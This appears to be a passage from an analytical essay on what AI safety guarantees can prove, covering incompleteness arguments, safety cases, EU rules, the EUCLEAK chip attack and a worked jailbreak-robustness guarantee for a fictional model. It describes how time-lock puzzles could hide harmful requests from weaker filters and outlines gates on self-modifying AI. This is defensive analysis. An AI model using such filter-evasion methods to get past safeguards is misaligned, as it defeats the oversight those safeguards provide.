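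A verifier in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework may answer "not proved", and the gatekeeper then blocks the action. This means that some safe programs will be rejected. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit in its title. A DNA company can tolerate these rejections if they affect few orders. Developers can also design programs to be easy to verify.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe a related conflict in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. Under their strict definitions, an AI cannot be accurate, be trusted to be accurate and always match human ability all at once. But an AI counts as accurate if it never makes a false claim, so it may decline to answer. A verifier that often declines will not always match human ability, but it does not need to.

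### NIST's incompleteness argument

In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof comes from Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev, a NIST scientist, adapts Kurt Gödel's result that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. The argument concerns the prompts that a policy blocks:

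1. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so for some of them it is true that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n.
2. Suppose a checker could confirm this for one of them. A simple program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
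3. Apart from the number n itself, which takes only a few digits to write, the search program has a fixed length. For large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts the statement the checker confirmed.
4. So there are true statements about blocked prompts that the checker can never confirm.

Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without a proof of that statement. The policy already blocks every prompt used in the proof. A filter that accepts only ten approved questions is a counterexample to the conclusion, because it is a finite set of rules and blocks every other question.

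Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length. One branch of its proof counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker correctly doesn't confirm a false statement.

NIST's conclusion may still be true of any chatbot open enough to be useful, but the evidence for that is the long record of successful jailbreaks. The same record supports NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

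### Filters with less computing power than the model

In 2025, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and their co-authors proved a result that does apply to filters. They used *time-lock puzzles*, which take a known amount of computing time to solve, even on many processors. An attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time solves it and answers the request. A filter that has to decide much faster cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the prompt through or block harmless prompts too. The researchers also described a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

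The theorem assumes that the puzzles are hard, which is unproved, like the cryptographic assumption behind HAWK, and that the filter has less computing time than the model. It proves only that models with this weakness exist, since a model must be able and willing to decode the puzzle and obey what it finds. Nobody has to deploy such a model, though a more capable model is more likely to be able to decode the puzzle.

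The result therefore weighs against trying to protect every model with a small filter that uses little computing time. It doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing time as the model, or a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. It also doesn't affect limits on payments, like the ones CaMeL can enforce, because the interpreter never has to classify the prompt.

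### Classifiers and verifiers for an AI that changes itself

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considered an AI that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Ideally, the gate would keep accepting safe changes indefinitely while the total risk of accepting an unsafe one stayed bounded.

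Suppose the gate is a classifier that scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps, the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change can total at most 1, so each can be at most one in a million. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe changes would reach it, whereas a verifier that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million.

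Scrivens proves that if the permitted risk falls quickly enough from step to step, a classifier will accept only a finite number of safe changes on average, even over infinite time. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier uses. On some schedules where the permitted risk falls more slowly, a classifier could in principle stay within that risk and accept an unlimited number of safe changes, but it would still accept far fewer changes than a verifier.

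The theorem does not apply to a sound verifier, because such a verifier never accepts a change without a proof. Scrivens's example uses a safe radius, much like the one for an image classifier. If the system's behaviour is at least a distance m from the nearest obstacle, and a parameter change of size 1 moves the behaviour by at most L, then any parameter change smaller than m/L is safe. With m = 1 and L = 20, the safe radius is 0.05.

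This works only in a defined operating domain, where somebody has specified the obstacles and proved the value of L. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model, the verifier handled changes to 147,456 parameters and accepted 35.2% of the safe changes, but it relied on an estimate of L. Without estimates, the guarantee covered changes to 17,408 parameters. The 35.2% is a share of all safe changes, including those that don't improve the model.

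Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that decides every case, and the time-lock result rules out a low-compute filter that protects every model. Scrivens's theorem rules out relying on an imperfect classifier indefinitely under the risk schedules it covers. Vassilev's proof doesn't establish a limit on filters. None of these results rules out a guarantee for one particular system with a stated specification, world model and attacker. For the DNA screen, the difficulty is knowing enough biology to write the world model.

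## What a deployment guarantee has to state

A safety guarantee can hold for one system against one kind of attacker, so the developer has to say which system and which attacker. "Our model is robust to jailbreaks" leaves out both. It also doesn't define a jailbreak, so nobody could refute it without first arguing about what it means.

### Ten conditions

1. *System and version.* The developer names the exact version, with its safeguards and settings. The seL4 theorems hold only for certain processors and build settings, and a retrained copy of an open-weight model is a different system from the one the developer tested.
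2. *Property and judge.* Both sides need to know in advance what counts as a breach and who decides. Anthropic places scams that involve no malware outside the scope of Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers. A jailbreak that produces a fraudulent letter therefore doesn't breach that safeguard, however much money the victim loses.
3. *The attacker's access.* An attacker who can see a filter's scores, or rewind a conversation after a block, needs fewer attempts than one who can only type into a chat window.
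4. *Attack budget.* Without a limit on money, time or queries, a single success at any cost refutes the guarantee. The developer also has to say what the budget pays for, since finding a jailbreak costs far more than copying one.
5. *Inputs and uses covered.* The no-crash proofs for the 123 libraries stop at 64 MB. A language model that refuses single questions in English may behave differently in Welsh, or in the middle of a long agent task.
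6. *Error rate, and what it is averaged over.* "At most 1% of attempts succeed" is a much weaker claim than "at most 1% of attackers succeed", because an attacker can keep trying.
7. *Trusted components.* Users can protect or replace a part that the developer didn't check only if they know which part it is.
8. *Monitoring and response.* The developer states what it watches for after release, how fast it reacts and whether it can revoke the guarantee. Otherwise an attacker can simply wait until the testing is over.
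9. *Duration and the events that end it.* An end date allows for gradual changes, such as cheaper computing and better attack tools. Some changes are sudden, such as a published jailbreak or stolen parameters, and the developer has to list those separately.
10. *Comparison.* The developer names the tools against which it measures added harm, and fixes the date. On a severity scale like Anthropic's, the same jailbreak scores lower once other tools catch up.

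### How a certified chip states them

Makers of security products have written down most of these conditions for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, the manufacturer of a passport chip or a firewall does this in a document called a *security target*. An independent laboratory tests the product against that document, and a public body issues the certificate.

The security target first defines what will be evaluated. This may be a whole product or only one part, such as the cryptographic section of a chip, but Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) warns against presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. The manufacturer then lists what the product protects, which threats it counters and any assumptions about its surroundings. The laboratory doesn't check the surroundings. If the manufacturer assumes that staff load the secret keys in a secure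 room, but a thief copies them there, the chip can meet every requirement and still fail to protect anything that depends on those keys.

Evaluators also grade the attacker on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. At one of the lower levels of testing, a certificate covers only Basic attackers. According to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence agency FMV, evaluators at that level don't consider attacks that need Moderate or greater skill and resources. Two products can therefore both be "Common Criteria certified" but differ greatly in strength.

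For smart cards, evaluators add up points for the attacker's time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it. These are the points for time:

| Time needed | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
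|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |

An attack that takes two months to develop and two months to repeat gets 13 points for time. If it still takes two months to develop but anyone can repeat it in ten minutes, it gets 5. Under the guide's worst-case assumption, the first attacker gives the second complete instructions. A universal jailbreak fits this description well because it may take weeks to find but minutes to paste.

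How long an attack can take and still be useful also depends on the defender's response. ENISA gives the example of a card whose owner can cancel its keys within days of losing it, which makes a week-long attack useless. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack may be worth a year's work.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

The YubiKey 5 is a small device that people plug into a computer to sign in to their accounts. It contains a certified chip, made by Infineon, whose main purpose is to keep a private key secret even from someone who holds the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract that key.

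The chip proves its identity by signing messages, and each signature satisfies an equation:

> s · k = h + r · d

In the equation sk = h + rd, all results are remainders after division by a fixed number N. An outsider can know s, h, r and N, but the private key d and a fresh random number k are secret. One equation isn't enough to find both, but anyone who learns k can solve for d. For example, if N = 11, s = 1, h = 5, r = 3 and k = 4, then 4 = 5 + 3d, so 3d = −1. The key d is 7, because 3 × 7 is 21, one less than a multiple of 11.

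To make a signature, the chip has to divide by a secret number, k. Infineon's software did this with a method whose running time depends on the divisor. It first disguised k by multiplying it by a random number, but that random number was too short. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions, worked out the disguised number from the timing, and removed the disguise to recover k.

After opening the device's plastic case, the attacker needs a few minutes of measurements and then about a day of computing. Roche estimates that the equipment costs about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that cost about another €30,000, but he considers it unnecessary. Finding the attack took him two years, with long breaks.

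The flaw had been in Infineon's software for 14 years. In that time, chips with the software passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest of the five levels of vulnerability testing. The security claim was precise but false. It covered this attack, unlike seL4's claim, which doesn't cover timing attacks. ENISA lists side-channel attacks among the methods for evaluators to consider, and such chips are meant to resist an attacker who holds them.

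If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. But they were probably far from independent, with similar laboratories applying similar methods to much the same software. They were also short. ENISA expects testing to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. Even at one person-month each, 80 evaluations add up to more than six person-years of work. AI companies also like to quote total testing hours, but that total is a poor measure of how many different ideas the testers tried.

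Roche instead bought a cheap smart card that had a similar chip and let him choose the keys, and he studied how it checks signatures. Checking involves no secrets, so programmers often leave out some of the protection there. This let him learn how the hidden method worked.

Because public certification reports name the chip and software versions, Roche could later use them to work out which products were probably affected and since when. For a time, the certified version was also the one without the repair. Infineon had a working repair by July 2024, but to Roche's knowledge it had not yet passed an evaluation when he published in September.

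Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate, because the attacker needs the device itself, special equipment and knowledge of the target's accounts. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advises people to keep using the devices, since their main purpose is to stop remote attackers who trick people into giving away passwords, and the flaw doesn't help those attackers. A guarantee that covers remote access and physical access separately can still hold for remote access after a flaw like this one breaks it for physical access.

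### Safety cases for language-model safeguards

A *safety case* adds the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear engineers have written safety cases since 1965. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model could give such help and argues that the safeguards prevent it.

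Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. It rests on four main claims:

1. The assistant can raise the risk in question only by helping novices along one known route. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. Tests give a cautious upper limit on that risk for at least the coming month.
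3. If the estimate approaches the agreed limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.
4. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

For the second claim, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The testers must be more skilled on average than the novices. They earn money for successes, own no shares in the company and are allowed to look for jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker would. When a tester does something that would get an account banned, the developer lets the tester continue but adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

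A model of attackers' behaviour then turns these hours into a risk:

> added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

The chances are averages over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. Five give up after one month, and the other five give up after six months. Getting past the safeguards triples the time everything takes, so a novice achieves as much in six months with the protected assistant as in two months with an unprotected one.

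| Situation | Chance of success in one month | Chance in six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.10 |

The protected assistant adds 0.05 successes a year, or $50 million in expected damage, compared with the $300 million it would add without safeguards. If the limit is $100 million, the developer may release the protected version.

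This calculation shows whether the price of a jailbreak is high enough, which the price alone cannot show. But it depends on figures that nobody can measure well. If 25 novices a year tried instead of ten, the added damage would be $125 million and the assistant would fail. Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their safety case is expert judgement.

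Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears and nobody fixes it. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A developer who reacts within one month would therefore be fast enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days to carry out, and they leave such threats to future work. Their case also doesn't cover a well-funded group with its own experts.

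The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a simpler procedure. They first state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably specifying the attackers they expect and their assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments and justify their conclusion. The institute would like outsiders to review that justification and developers to publish it, with redactions if necessary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to explore documents of this kind.

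Engineers from older industries find AI safety cases too narrow. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most of them start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers have to show how they reduced risk in the design as well as test the aircraft, and they keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft retires. A similar safety case for a language model would cover decisions such as what to leave out of the training data. The criticism is fair, but AI developers have to rely more on tests, because they have no theory of why a model refuses that compares with an engineer's calculation of the load on a wing.

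### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, and the article names several methods of attack, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission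 proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

Article 15 does not specify the attacker's access and budget, the error rate under attack, the end date or the comparison. A provider could write "tested against adversarial examples" without saying whether the attacker could read the parameters, although that access can determine whether an attack takes minutes or weeks.

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company prepares a report on each model for the EU's AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being valid. The company must report serious incidents and generally has to update the report on its most capable models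 at least every six months. These requirements come close to a full statement of conditions 8 and 9.

The code is much less specific about attackers. Companies have to define which kinds of attacker their security against theft of a model's parameters is meant to stop, but their safeguards against jailbreaks only have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code sets no attack budget or maximum error rate, and companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's model took a hundred times as much effort to jailbreak as the other's. Customers might not notice the difference, since companies need to publish at most a summary of the report.

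### "Our model is robust to jailbreaks", rewritten

Suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield, wants to make this claim about its model Heron 2.1. A complete version could look like this:

| Condition | Larkfield's statement |
|---|---|
| System and version | Heron 2.1 on Larkfield's own servers, with at least the safeguards of 1 December 2026 |
| Property and judge | No universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, meaning one that gets usable answers to 75 of 100 fixed requests; two outside chemists grade the answers |
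| Attacker's access | Up to five customer accounts and a description of the safeguards, but no parameters or classifier scores |
| Attack budget | $4,000 to find the jailbreak, including the attacker's time at $100 an hour |
| Inputs and uses | Text in 12 listed languages, in conversations of up to 200 turns, without agent tools |
| Error rate | At most 5% of such attackers succeed, with 95% confidence |
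| Trusted components | The login system, and the employees who can reach the parameters |
| Monitoring and response | Daily review of flagged conversations; within 72 hours of confirming a jailbreak, Larkfield blocks it or switches off chemistry answers |
| Duration and closing events | Until 1 June 2027, or until Larkfield changes the model, the parameters leak or somebody publishes a working jailbreak |
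| Comparison | An answer counts as usable only if it goes beyond what search engines and open-weight models offered on 1 December 2026 |

To support the 5%, Larkfield could draw 60 testers at random from a large pool of professionals and give each of them $4,000. If all 60 failed, the rule of three would give the 5% bound. The test would cost $240,000, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than the people in the pool. A 5% success rate would still allow 50 successes among 1,000 attackers, and any of those 50 might publish the jailbreak. Larkfield's promise to react within 72 hours therefore matters as much as the error rate.

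The end date needs its own calculation. Suppose that a team of specialists with a larger budget did find a universal jailbreak, for $16,000. Larkfield blocked it and expects the next one to cost about the same today. If the cost halves every six months, it falls as follows:

| Date | Estimated cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | $16,000 |
| June 2027 | $8,000 |
| December 2027 | $4,000 |
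| June 2028 | $2,000 |
| December 2028 | $1,000 |

The number of months until the cost reaches the guaranteed budget is:

> months = 6 · log₂(cost today / budget)

For $16,000 and $4,000, this gives 6 × 2, or 12 months. Larkfield ends the guarantee after six months, when the estimated cost is still twice the budget, because a cheaper attack that the specialists missed may already exist. Without an end date, "withstands attackers with $4,000" would still be on the website in December 2028, when an attack cost $1,000.

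The halving time is an assumption, and Larkfield would have to check it by repeating the test. If the cost halved every two months instead, it would reach $4,000 after four months, before the guarantee expired.

### Objections to precise guarantees

Larkfield's table would also help attackers by showing them that nobody has tested Heron with agent tools or in a thirteenth language. Researchers have already used the published safe radius of image classifiers to find adversarial examples faster. But attackers can discover such limits by trying, while an honest customer who wants to use Heron as an agent may never find out without the table that the guarantee doesn't apply. Larkfield can publish the ten conditions but show the working attacks and filter details only to outside reviewers, much as the UK institute suggests. If it knows of a serious weakness outside the guarantee, it should block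 that use before it publishes the table.

A second objection is that nobody will read all this. The first part of the Common Criteria is 167 pages long. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to approve a decision they have already made. Most customers will see only one sentence, which could be: "Until June 2027, at most one in 20 attackers with $4,000 will find a way to make Heron help with chemical weapons." That sentence leaves out six or seven of the conditions but keeps the ones that readers are most likely to misjudge. A careless summary can omit those, as Anthropic's statement of 12 June 2026 did.

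A developer can state a guarantee without listing every possible attack, which would be impossible because some haven't been invented yet. Larkfield describes attackers by their access and money, so a completely new technique that costs $3,000 still counts as a breach. The chip that EUCLEAK broke was likewise supposed to resist anyone with the level of skill and equipment the attack required. That included attackers using a new method, and to Roche's knowledge nobody had ever attacked the chip's method of division through a side channel.

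The evidence is limited because Larkfield's 60 testers can try only the attacks they think of. If they all think alike, their failed attacks are no better evidence than those 80 evaluations. The developer can hire people with different backgrounds and leave a wider margin, but it can't calculate how likely a new kind of attack is. It can promise to respond to any attack within 72 hours, but that promise offers little protection if people have already downloaded the model or the harm takes less than three days.
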